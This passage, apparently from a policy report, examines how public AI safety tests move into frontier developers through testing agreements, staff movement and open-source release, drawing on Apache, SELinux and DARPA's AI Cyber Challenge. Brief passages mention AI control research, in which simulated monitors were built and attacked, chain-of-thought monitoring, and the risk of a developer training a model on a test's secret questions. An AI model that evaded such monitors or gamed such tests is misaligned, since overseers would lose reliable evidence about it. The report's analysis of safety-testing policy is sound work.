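| UK AISI with Microsoft (May 2026) | Not stated | Technical and operational experience | Methods for testing dangerous abilities and safeguards |

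The oldest American testing agreements date from August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described them as memoranda of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. By May 2026 the government had renegotiated both agreements to match instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) cited a spokesperson who said the partnerships continued under updated memoranda.

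The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were announced at the same time. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* did not give their legal form but described them as building on the earlier partnerships, so they are probably memoranda too. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, because evaluators learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer. The agreements also allow staff from other parts of the government to test models in classified facilities.

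A memorandum avoids some of what went wrong at Livermore. The two sides have less reason to spend months on patents that neither wants, and they can change the work as the models change. NIST says it drafted the 2026 agreements to be flexible for this reason. CAISI's work is also close to what its government does well, unlike that of a weapons laboratory doing short-term jobs for a manufacturer. The developers have more than enough engineers to use what CAISI tells them.

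CAISI's agreements mostly have the company send a model and the government send back findings, such as flaws in the company's safeguards. The government can keep its method to itself, and if the method is classified, most of the company's engineers can't see it. Even after an excellent evaluation, the company may be unable to repeat it on its next model.

CAISI also has very little money. The lithography project spent about $83 million a year in the late 1990s, more than eight times CAISI's entire budget today. CAISI could not pay for the engineering needed to turn a working test into one that runs automatically inside a company, at least not for five developers. The developers could easily afford it, but the announced terms don't commit them to paying for it.

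Copying the lithography agreement completely would be a mistake, though. The chip makers paid for the research and directed it, which worked because they would lose money if the machines failed. A developer that paid for and directed the tests of its own models would gain from easy tests. It makes more sense for companies to pay for the engineering and for the government to decide what the tests measure and what counts as a bad result. The chip makers' arrangement might work well for tools that a company uses only to find and fix its own problems, because those raise less of a conflict.

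Microsoft's agreement with CAISI comes closest to joint development. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft says the two sides will develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for testing systems under attack, and promises to apply what it learns directly to how it designs, tests and releases its products. If it does, it will have helped build the method it uses, much as the chip makers did. The announcement gives no budget or timetable, so it is hard to tell how much work is behind it.

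### The two CRADAs

OpenMined, a non-profit, writes open-source software for analysing data without handing it over. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes joint research on how to evaluate a model when the model, the test or the data has to stay confidential. GridTest has this problem because the laboratory doesn't want the developer to see the questions, and the developer doesn't want the laboratory to have a copy of the model. Software that ran the test and released only the score would satisfy both.

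OpenMined already gives its software away, so ownership should be easier to settle than it was at Livermore. The project is also close to both partners' expertise. But the eventual users are the frontier developers, none of whom is a party to the agreement. The lithography project had a similar gap between the researchers and the company that eventually built the machines, but its future users were in charge from the start. CAISI and OpenMined would benefit from having a developer try an early version.

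The other CRADA is a standard agreement that NIST asked every member of its AI consortium to sign. The consortium launched in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, who work with NIST on guidance for testing AI systems. A standard contract saves a lot of negotiation, and guidance from NIST can spread widely, as its Cybersecurity Framework did. But in a group this large, no single user's needs set the agenda, and companies are unlikely to share unreleased models or details of their safeguards with competitors. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that removed the references to AI safety.

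### The British memoranda

The British agreements are more openly informal. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which the British science department signed with Google, lasts 36 months, is not legally binding and commits neither side to spend anything. It promises AISI "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models. It also covers a possible version of Google's Gemini model for government departments, so the department is a potential customer of the company whose models its institute tests. The memorandum states that taking part will neither help nor harm Google in competing for government contracts.

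A separate research memorandum between AISI and Google DeepMind goes beyond testing. According to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), the company will share proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two sides will publish together. One research topic is how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Such monitoring is useful only if the developer does it, and here the developer's own researchers are helping to work out how. In this respect the agreement resembles the lithography project more than CAISI's testing agreements do.

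According to OpenAI, its July 2025 memorandum with Britain also contains non-binding commitments, including a new programme for sharing technical information with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), writes that the memoranda with Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere also include commitments to work with the institute. These commitments have had some practical effect despite their weak legal force. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave AISI access to non-public tools and details of their safeguards, which AISI says helped its evaluations.

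Companies have also begun to fund public research. OpenAI is contributing about £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as their makers intend. That is about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft is also contributing, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The chip makers had one problem in common and paid three laboratories to solve it, whereas this money supports 60 projects in eight countries. That probably makes the research more independent, but it gives OpenAI less reason to assign its own engineers to any particular result.

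### Agreements that depend on goodwill

Companies and governments can abandon a non-binding memorandum at any time. The Trump administration asked American developers not to show unreleased models to UK AISI, despite the institute's agreements with several of them. It had dropped the request by October 2026, according to a Telegraph story republished in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

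CAISI's position is also unsettled. It has had three heads since April 2026, counting the acting one, and ABC News reported that critics feared its findings could be "altered or muted" now that its officials answer informally to the White House. Others thought the change might bring it more influence and money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move there. A joint project that needs two or three years could easily still be running after the people who agreed to it have left. A binding contract would not prevent this, but a CRADA with an agreed budget and plan of work would at least give a new director something to continue.

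The newest American arrangements also favour short tests over joint development. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets them, and tells national security agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability. Thirty days may be enough to run a test, but is too short for the two sides to develop one together and install it at the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the head of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, and calls for independent research centres to check the work.

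Staff exchange mattered most at Livermore, and it is also the hardest feature to find in the new agreements. The companies that gained most there had rotated staff, and the chip makers sent people to work in the laboratories. The British government's memorandum with Google DeepMind provides for sharing technical information and for joint research, but not for exchanging staff. A Google DeepMind engineer who wants to use one of AISI's methods will probably have to start from a joint paper and a few calls.

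## People changing jobs: how know-how travels

A joint paper and a few calls leave out a lot of what a tool's builders know. Much of it is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people use but haven't written down, and sometimes couldn't. *Is Science a Public Good?* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out that the French Laundry, a restaurant in California, stayed in business even after its chef, Thomas Keller, published its recipes.

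Scientists have the same difficulty with each other's work. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories trying to copy a new gas laser from a Canadian defence laboratory. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in personal contact with people who had a working laser. No laboratory got the laser to work from written sources alone, and talking to someone who understood it but had never built one was not enough either.

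Suppose the national laboratory publishes all of GridTest: the questions, the scoring code and a paper. One of the authors also knows that models do far worse if they run out of time, that several questions are easier than they look, and that a sudden jump in the score usually means the model has found the answers online. A good manual would cover some of this, but she may not realise she knows something until an engineer shows her a strange result. Without her help, a developer might get a score of 20 per cent from a model that could have reached 60, and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

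### Papers, patents and people

In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) compared three things companies can get from public science: published papers, university patents and people with doctorates. They used data from 1980 to 2015 on American listed companies that did research and had at least one patent. They used the first five years of each company's record to identify the fields it worked in, which left 3,372 companies for the estimates.

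They then measured how much science relevant to each company was coming from universities and other public institutions. They counted papers in the fields where the company's scientists had published, and university patents in the classes where the company had patented. To measure the supply of people, they took 771,023 American doctoral dissertations in the sciences and used a language model to compare their abstracts with those of the company's patents. A dissertation counted as relevant if it was among the 1,000 closest to any one of those patents.

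A simple comparison would be misleading, because when a new technology takes off, universities and companies both do more work on it. Arora and colleagues needed changes in public science that had nothing to do with technology, and they found them in Congress. Appropriations subcommittees draft the budgets of the federal agencies that pay for research. These budgets tend to be larger when the majority party has only a narrow lead on the subcommittee, perhaps because it has to buy the minority's cooperation, and when more of the members are Democrats. The researchers used both patterns to predict each agency's research budget. They then calculated how exposed each company was to the predicted money. For papers, the formula was:

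Z = s₁F₁ + s₂F₂ + … + sₙFₙ

Here s₁ is the share of the company's earlier publications that fell in field 1. F₁ is the predicted federal support for that field, calculated by multiplying each agency's predicted budget by the share of the field's papers it funded, then adding the results. A chip company that publishes mostly in physics therefore gains more from a generous Energy Department subcommittee than a drug company does. The researchers traced funding for dissertations through the student's supervisor, and funding for university patents through the papers the patents cited.

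The method works only if the subcommittees affect companies through public science alone. Congress also funds government contracts, so the researchers controlled for each company's own federal grants and contracts.

The table shows the estimated effect on a company when the supply of relevant university patents or doctorates rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies differ.

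| Company outcome | More university patents | More doctorates |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | −51% | +53% |
| Scientific publications | −33% | +22% |
| Eminent scientists employed | −8% | +9% |
| Research spending | −38% | +33% |

The fall in research spending is the least certain of these figures. Additional papers had little or no effect on any of the four outcomes. University patents probably harm companies because start-ups turn them into competing products. The companies' market value also fell. When more people earn doctorates, research becomes cheaper for companies because they have more suitable people to hire.

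The headline percentages are somewhat inflated. The average company had about 6,400 relevant dissertations in a five-year period and the standard deviation was 9,700, so an increase of one standard deviation from the average means two and a half times as many dissertations. The researchers found that 1 per cent more dissertations led to about 0.34 per cent more company patents, and they scaled this effect up proportionally. But their equation implies that each additional dissertation matters less than the one before. Applying the equation to the full increase gives smaller but still large effects, with about 38 per cent more company patents instead of 53 when dissertations increase, and about 25 per cent fewer instead of 51 when university patents increase.

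### Companies at the frontier

Arora and colleagues defined technology leaders as the 10% of companies that, in a given year, had the most patents combining technology classes in a new way. These companies showed no loss from university patents, and their gain in patents from more doctorates was about 50% larger than at other companies. Owning especially valuable patents made no consistent difference, so technical leadership seems to matter more than a strong market position. Frontier developers are leaders in this sense, and their large research staffs can make use of a well-trained newcomer.

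The result for papers is surprising because research managers surveyed by Cohen, Nelson and Walsh rated publications more highly than patents or licences. Both findings could be right, since a company's scientists may depend on papers but already have more than they can read, and so produce no more when universities publish 10 per cent more of them. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024), in slides for a National Academies webinar, reported that in simpler regressions the result also held for Nobel Prize-winning papers and after delays of up to ten years. They speculated that the ideas in the papers were too undeveloped to use, or that many companies had cut their own research so far that they could no longer absorb them.

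*Management Science* accepted a revised version of the study in April 2026, according to Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2026). *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation* keeps the direction of all three results but qualifies the one about papers. It reports that papers produce little direct response at the time, on average, and matter more in the life sciences and to companies near the technological frontier. This makes the study less discouraging for a public institute that mostly publishes. The percentages in the table come from the 2023 working paper.

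The study measures how much research a company does, not whether it uses a particular tool. A new employee may increase a company's patents because she is clever, without bringing any specific method. Patents are also a poor measure of software, and a safety test would rarely be patented. The data end in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded. They cover newly trained scientists, while the person a developer would want for GridTest has years of experience in a government laboratory.

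### Following individual scientists

University of Michigan's *Private-sector workers with PhDs help stimulate economy* describes another American study, in which researchers from four universities and the Census Bureau tracked where people went after earning doctorates on funded research projects. They linked eight universities' records to census data for people who graduated between 2009 and 2011. Almost 40 per cent went into industry, where they tended to join large, well-paying employers in technology and professional services. The study shows that public money trains many of industry's researchers, but it can't show which of their methods the employers went on to use.

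National laboratories may have a disadvantage here. Tartari and Stern (2021), as discussed by Arora and colleagues, found that more funding for universities led to more start-ups nearby, while more funding for national laboratories did not. A possible reason is that trained people leave universities every year, whereas laboratories try to keep their staff. If so, a university group that builds an interpretability tool can pass on its know-how through graduates who join AI developers, a route the weapons laboratories mostly lack.

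Arifur Rahman's career is a traceable case of know-how moving with a person. He finished a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in December 2000 on the connections inside computer chips. The next year he was hired by Lattice, a chip company whose patents closely resembled his dissertation. From 2002 he produced semiconductor patents for Lattice, and later for Intel, Altera and Xilinx. Arora and colleagues also found more than a hundred patents that cite the published version of his work, including some belonging to IBM and Texas Instruments. The published work was evidently useful as well, at least to companies with enough expertise of their own.

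### Moves between developers and public bodies

In a similar case from AI safety, know-how moved from companies to government. Geoffrey Irving helped invent debate at OpenAI in 2018. In this method, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that a false argument is easier to expose than to defend. Irving kept working on the idea at DeepMind, and UK AISI's researchers took it up after he became a research director there in April 2024. The papers had been public for six years by then, so his arrival probably explains why they took it up.

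Irving later became the institute's chief scientist. In 2026 he announced that he was leaving to start a non-profit in California but would remain an adviser. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls that when he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he would have wanted to do belonged inside a developer. He now calls this "a bad take", though he still thinks some work goes most smoothly there, such as large-scale training and research that needs full access to the inner workings of the most capable models. The later stages of adopting a public tool often need the same access.

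He also describes a method that reached companies by an unknown route. When UK AISI began its research on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, no developer had such defences in place, so the institute's researchers had to build simulated ones and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. The institute's work may have influenced them, but their engineers could also have read other people's papers or had the same idea themselves.

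Collin Burns comes closest to being an example of a researcher who brought a publicly developed safety tool into an AI company. As a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, he led work on a probe that searches a model's internal activity for signs of whether a statement is true, without using human-labelled examples. He then joined OpenAI and led a study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Both projects were about drawing out a model's knowledge when people can't check its answers. He clearly kept working on the same problem at OpenAI, but it is less clear that he brought his method with him, since the OpenAI study relied mainly on retraining models, not on the probe.

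Burns later worked at Anthropic, and in April 2026 the American government chose him to lead CAISI. Khanna (2026) wrote in a letter to the commerce secretary that Burns was ousted four days into the job. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the White House had forced him out and that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was fighting the administration. In Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce Department official instead thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided on someone else. That was Chris Fall, who resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. What happened to Burns may have discouraged other researchers at AI developers from joining CAISI.

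Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's first director, moved from government to an AI company. She negotiated the 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and left in February 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She now runs Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. Her knowledge of how the government tests models must be useful there. But her job is to spread the benefits of AI, and nothing suggests that she brought a particular test to the company.

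### Pay

UK AISI can pay staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000, or about $195,000, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Many of these staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". The ordinary American federal pay scale has a similar limit, a little under $200,000.

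AI developers can nearly always afford to hire someone they want from a public team. This should help transfer, because a company could offer GridTest's author ten times her present salary without having to justify the expense internally. It also means that developers choose who moves. They are likely to want people who can make their models more capable or help them deal with governments, and may give lower priority to someone who wrote an awkward safety test.

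UK AISI has recruited staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies despite its low pay. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. People who accept such a large pay cut presumably care about the work, but the phrase "tour of duty" suggests that many of them plan to leave.

### Conflicts of interest

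Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who helped to found UK AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining. The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion in early 2023 and reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion, so selling to avoid a conflict of interest was expensive. A researcher who joins government from an AI developer faces the same conflict if most of her savings are in the developer's shares. American law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, which would include testing that developer's models.

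Rules for people who leave government are mostly about influence. A former American official may never represent her new employer to the government on a specific matter she handled in office, such as the employer's testing agreement. British civil servants may need permission to take an outside job, and senior ones may have to wait before starting. These rules do little to stop an engineer from explaining to her new colleagues how a test works, unless the details are classified or belong to another company.

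Following the formal rules may not be enough to prevent objections. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to keep both jobs. ARIA also buys services from Anthropic, so a government department reviewed the arrangement and approved it provided that Clifford stayed out of any ARIA business that might create a conflict of interest. Nobody had accused him of doing anything improper, but members of Parliament objected, and he resigned as chair five days after joining the company, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

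Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that officials who leave government and soon take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution. This is a good objection to a move like Clifford's. It is weaker for an engineer who knows how to run a safety test, because the government wants the company to run it well. But she also knows how to pass the test. If she has seen GridTest's secret questions, her new employer could train its model on very similar ones, perhaps without her intending it. She may also have seen the safeguards of three rival developers. If those rivals expect testers to join competitors, they will show the next tester less.

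### What the public team loses

If three people maintain GridTest and a frontier developer hires the one who understands the scoring, a month later that developer will probably run the test better than anyone else. Its competitors still use the public version, which the two remaining maintainers have to update while trying to hire a replacement on a government salary. If they can't keep it up to date, one company will have a good private version while the others have an outdated public one. The effect on the public will be much like that of an exclusive licence, even though nobody decided to grant one.

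The loss is smaller when several people understand the tool, or when it needs little further work. She might also have left anyway. If her tour of duty is over, it is better for her to take her knowledge to a developer that will use the test than to a start-up in another field. A non-profit that works with every developer may be better still. People who had worked on Inspect did this with Meridian Labs, and Irving's new organisation could do something similar for his research.

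Other parts of government also recruit from public teams. UK AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved up to a wider AI role in its parent department, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Jade Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025 while still the institute's chief technology officer. Since September 2026 she has been its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These moves may give the institute more influence over policy, but they don't help developers use its tools.

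A secondment, in which an employer lends someone out for a fixed period, could spread the know-how without the employer losing the person. GridTest's author could spend three months at one developer and three at the next, and come back knowing how each company used the test. CAISI couldn't arrange this under the main American law on staff exchanges, which covers universities, state governments and non-profits but not commercial companies. A CRADA would be a more natural route, since both sides can contribute staff. Few developers would want a visitor who was going to a competitor next, so they would probably let her work on the test but keep her away from everything else.

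## Open release: how free public software spreads, and who maintains it

If the national laboratory publishes GridTest and its code online, an engineer at a developer could have it running the same day, without a licence, a CRADA or a visitor from the laboratory. Making it a test the company relies on takes much longer, and the laboratory may never learn whether that happened.

### From a download to dependable use

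The engineer first has to find GridTest among the many tests researchers publish, probably through a paper or a colleague. Then she tries it on an old model. If the result interests anyone, the company has to integrate the test before it can use it regularly. That means connecting it to the systems that run the company's models, storing the scores somewhere useful and getting the security team to approve the code.

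A company that uses a laboratory's public safety tool will eventually fix a bug or add a feature. If it keeps the change private, it has to redo the work each time the laboratory publishes a new version. Contributing the change to the public code avoids this, so companies often contribute out of self-interest. Somebody also has to keep maintaining the public code by reviewing contributions, replacing test questions that have become too easy, and making repairs when other software it depends on changes.

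When a laboratory releases a tool openly, a company can use it without paying or negotiating for a licence. The company also depends less on the laboratory, because it keeps the code and the right to repair it even if the laboratory loses its funding. But integrating the tool takes as much work as it would with a licensed one, and the laboratory has no obligation to answer the engineers' questions. If the tool is a safety test, the company also has to trust it enough to act on a bad score. Its engineers can read the code, but they can't learn from it whether a model that plans attacks well in a test could help with a real one.

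### The Apache web server

In the early 1990s the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a federally funded centre at the University of Illinois, developed Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular. Browsers get pages from programs called web servers. CERN, the European physics laboratory, already had one, but Marc Andreessen of the Mosaic team found it too large and complex. According to a recollection published by the Apache Software Foundation, he thought a small server that was easy to understand would spread more widely. Rob McCool wrote most of the new server, and NCSA put it in the public domain.

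By February 1995 NCSA's server was the most popular on the web, but its developer, Rob McCool, had left NCSA in mid-1994 and development had stalled. Many webmasters had written their own fixes and extensions, and a small group of them got in touch by email to combine these patches, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache HTTP Server Project*. Brian Behlendorf and Cliff Skolnick set up a mailing list. Behlendorf later called the project "more an act of self-preservation" than an attempt to build a great server (quoted in Cybercultural's *1995*). In April 1995 the group announced Apache, which was based on version 1.3 of NCSA's server.

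NCSA restarted its own work at about the same time, and two of its programmers joined the Apache mailing list to share fixes. Within a year or so Apache had overtaken the original. In 1999 the group set up the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, to give the project legal and financial support.

The software survived after its main developer left the university because its users needed it every day, knew how to program and didn't need anyone's permission to change it. Frontier developers also have plenty of programmers, but there are only a handful of these companies, while Apache could draw on thousands of webmasters. They also have less incentive to maintain a tool. A webmaster whose server crashed heard about it within minutes. If GridTest breaks and starts giving every model a low score, the developer may not notice, or may be content with the low scores.

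Because Apache is free, its users' spending tells statisticians almost nothing about its value. The economists Shane Greenstein and Frank Nagle set out to measure what official figures missed, and Greenstein introduced the work in Digitopoly's *How Much Apache?* (2014). A public web server answers anyone who contacts it and usually gives the name of its software, so they could count Apache from outside. They took a 1 per cent sample of these servers in the United States and priced each copy of Apache at what a comparable commercial product would have cost. In outline, the calculation was:

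V = 100 × n × p

*Digital Dark Matter and the Economic Contribution of Apache* (2014) multiplied the number of Apache servers in its sample by the price of the commercial substitute, and put the total at between $2 billion and $12 billion. This was equivalent to 1.3 to 8.7 per cent of the US stock of packaged software, and was a very high return on the federal money that had gone into NCSA.

The estimate could be too high, since some people who used Apache for free would not have paid for a substitute. It could also be too low, because the sample left out servers that companies ran only for their own staff. And webmasters might have built something similar on CERN's code if NCSA's had never existed, so not all of the value is due to NCSA. But other evidence also suggests that the statistics miss a lot. In *Hidden Software and Veiled Value Creation*, Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein linked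 data on web servers to more than 200,000 medium and large American organisations between 2001 and 2018 and found over $4.5 billion of mismeasured server software.

### Security-Enhanced Linux

Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) is closer to a safety tool, because it is meant to limit the harm a program can do. On an ordinary Linux computer, a program with administrator rights can do almost anything, so an attacker who takes over that program controls the machine. SELinux adds a policy that lists what each program may do. The kernel, the core of the operating system, blocks everything else.

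The US National Security Agency (NSA) built a prototype of SELinux, a security-enhanced version of Linux, with three outside organisations and published it in December 2000. NSA's *National Security Agency Shares Security Enhancements to LINUX* (2001) announced that the agency would work with the Linux community towards "eventual inclusion into Linux". If SELinux were included, companies would receive it with software they already used, without having to discover it.

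When the NSA presented SELinux in March 2001, several other groups had their own security systems. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, described a general framework that any of these systems could plug into, rather than simply accepting the NSA's design. The NSA's researchers and some of their rivals built the framework together, and SELinux entered the main version of Linux in 2003 as one of several possible modules.

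The NSA's strict policy then turned out to be too strict for ordinary users. Testing in Fedora, a free version of Linux sponsored by the software company Red Hat, revealed hundreds of problems. *Inside SELinux on Fedora Core 3* (Edge, 2004) reported that no single strict policy would suit all of Fedora's users. Even the rules for a program that sets the computer's clock had to list its files, its network port and much else. According to eWeek, Fedora Core 2 came with SELinux switched off because of these problems. The next version switched it on with a "targeted" policy that restricted only nine network programs. Red Hat supported only the targeted policy in its commercial product.

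The version that spread was therefore much weaker than the one the NSA had written. It probably still did more good, because a strict policy doesn't protect people who switch it off. A public body that publishes a safety test should expect companies to make similar compromises, such as running a tenth of the questions on each new version of a model and the full test only before release.

SELinux reached phones more gradually. According to the NSA's account in *Security Enhancements (SE) for Android* (Smalley, 2014), Google invited the agency to submit its code three days after the release, and Samsung began working with the agency two months later.

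| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2012 | The NSA publishes a version of SELinux for Android |
| April 2013 | Samsung sells the first phone with it, which only logs violations |
| July 2013 | Google includes it in Android 4.3, which also only logs violations |
| October 2013 | Android 4.4 blocks violations by four critical system programs |
| November 2014 | Android 5.0 blocks violations by all programs |

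The logging stage let Google and Samsung see what the policy would break before they enforced it. An AI developer could introduce a safety test in the same way, by recording scores for several models before letting a bad score delay a release. According to the Android Open Source Project documentation, engineers can still put one part of the system in logging mode while they write rules for it, and keep the policy enforced everywhere else.

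After its public release, SELinux took three years to get into Linux and fourteen to cover all of Android, although the first Android phone only appeared in 2008. A safety test written for this year's AI models would be useless long before fourteen years had passed.

The NSA's involvement also made some people suspicious. In a 2005 mailing-list thread, an NSA developer pointed out that all the code was open and that outsiders had contributed a good deal of it (quoted in a reply by Hally, 2005, *NSA motives*). One user still found it odd that an agency famous for spying was helping to make Linux more secure. Publishing code doesn't settle questions about motives, but it lets sceptics inspect the code. In 2023 the maintainers removed the agency's name from the code, and Phoronix's *SELinux In Linux 6.6 Removes References To Its Origins* quoted one of them calling SELinux "a true community project".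 An AI developer that distrusts a government test could likewise read its code, if the government publishes it.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA announced a competition in 2023 for AI systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it, and the prizes totalled $30.5 million. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, and all of them released their systems under an open-source licence, as DARPA required.

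Seven months later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) described all seven systems as "largely unusable outside their original teams". A review of the code found three obstacles. First, each team had built its own version of the same basic services, such as a way to limit spending on AI models, and would have to maintain them alone. Second, the systems were written for the competition's cloud computers, which the organisers had since shut down. The winner, ATLANTIS, needed more than 20 of them. Third, each system was a single block, so nobody could combine one team's bug finder with another's repair tool. The description is slightly harsh, since by the paper's own count three teams had released a version that ran without the cloud and a fourth had published instructions for running its system locally.

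Chin and colleagues then built a common framework, OSS-CRS, and moved three parts of ATLANTIS into it. Moving them took about eight person-days, not counting work on the framework. The parts ran on a single machine, with up to $50 of AI model use per project, and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. So a few days of integration made parts of an award-winning system usable. But several of the people who did the integration were from the team that had built ATLANTIS. Outsiders would probably have needed longer, for the same reasons that they would struggle with GridTest without its author.

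The competition's design helps explain the problem. It rewarded teams for finding and fixing bugs on DARPA's computers, not for making their systems easy to install. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced another $1.4 million, about a twentieth of the main prize money, for integrating the technology into real software. A funder that wants companies to use a tool could spend more of the money on integration, or have a future user judge the entries.

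Most of the known users today are the teams that built the systems. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that one team's FuzzingBrain has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and repaired 36. The winning team has used OSS-CRS to find 25 more in 16 projects. Outsiders benefit from the repairs without running the tools. According to CyberScoop, Andrew Carney, who managed the competition for DARPA, told reporters he hoped programmers would use the technology while still writing their software. There is little public evidence yet that companies do this routinely.

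Part of the difficulty is that maintainers cannot assume AI-generated bug reports and repairs are correct. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for bug reports after a flood of unconfirmed AI-written ones. The competition's organisers therefore had specialists reproduce each bug before reporting it, and some of the bugs did not count as security problems under the affected project's own rules. Jeff Diecks of the Linux Foundation wrote that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-generated repairs by hand and found that 20 to 40 per cent were wrong, even though they had passed every automatic check. Even when the software is free, maintainers still have to pay for someone's time to check its output.

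### Why adoption is hard to see

Apache's use was unusually easy to count because web servers send the name of their software to any computer that connects. With SELinux, anyone could read the published Android code or examine a phone, but even the NSA's developers could see only part of Google's work. Smalley said in a 2014 talk that his team had "no insight" into Google's internal version and was guessing about the next release from the public one.

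The use of a safety test is hard to trace because a developer can run it on an unreleased model, inside its own network, and publish nothing. Download counts are of little help because automated checks inflate them. Building a function into the test to report each use would probably not work either, because a sensible security team would not let a program send messages out of a network that holds an unreleased model.

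Bug reports and contributed code are better evidence of use. An engineer who reports that GridTest fails on models with very long inputs has run it, and if she sends a fix, her company probably plans to run it again. The laboratory could also offer a mailing list for urgent corrections, which would give regular users a reason to identify themselves. These methods would still miss companies that use the test without trouble and never write in, so silence does not show that the release failed.

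### What to publish and what to keep back

The main objection to open release is that it can help the wrong people, or spoil a test by letting its questions into training data. The laboratory can put a unique string in every test file so that developers can find and remove the files from their training data. But this depends on the developers' cooperation, and it misses copies posted without the string.

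The usual response is to release the framework and withhold the sensitive content. GridTest's framework would be the code that gives a model questions and tools and records its score, while the content would be the questions about real power networks. UK AISI similarly lets anyone download Inspect but does not publish its most sensitive tests. This keeps much of the benefit of openness, because most of the integration work is in connecting the framework, and a developer who has done that can add another set of questions with little effort.

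SELinux is similarly divided into code that enforces rules and a policy that contains them. Samsung took the NSA's code and adapted its policy. But the NSA had published that policy, which is how Fedora's users found hundreds of problems in it. If the agency had kept the policy secret, most of those problems would presumably have remained. Secret test questions will have mistakes too, and fewer people will be able to notice them. The laboratory can reduce this problem by publishing a sample of the questions, releasing old ones when it replaces them, and paying a few outside experts with security clearance to check the rest.

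The division works less well for tools that attack. If a program breaks a model's safeguards automatically, the program itself is the dangerous part, and withholding it leaves little to release. DARPA had the AI Cyber Challenge systems released even though they also help attackers find security flaws. Chin and colleagues published their framework but withheld the details of individual bugs until 30 days after a repair. This seems reasonable for software that maintainers can fix in a few weeks, but it would be much harder to defend for a weakness in power stations that will take years to repair.

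### Choosing a licence

| Type | Example | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Public domain | NCSA's web server | Nothing |
| Permissive | Apache, Inspect | Keep the copyright and licence notices |
| Copyleft (GPL) | SELinux in the Linux kernel | Offer the source code of any version it distributes, under the same licence |
| Network copyleft (AGPL) | Some database software | Also offer the source code to outsiders who use a modified version over a network |

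Copyleft was the natural choice for SELinux because Linux itself uses the GPL. A phone maker therefore can't sell a phone with an improved kernel and keep the improvements secret. But a developer that runs GridTest only on its own computers could keep its changes private even under the GPL.

The laboratory would therefore gain little from frontier developers by using copyleft, and it might put some of them off. Company lawyers tend to approve permissive licences quickly and question others, and Google generally forbids its engineers to use AGPL software. Copyleft makes more sense if the laboratory expects testing companies to sell improved versions of GridTest, because their customers would then get the improved code and could pass it on. For most safety tests, a permissive licence seems better.

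### Who looks after the code

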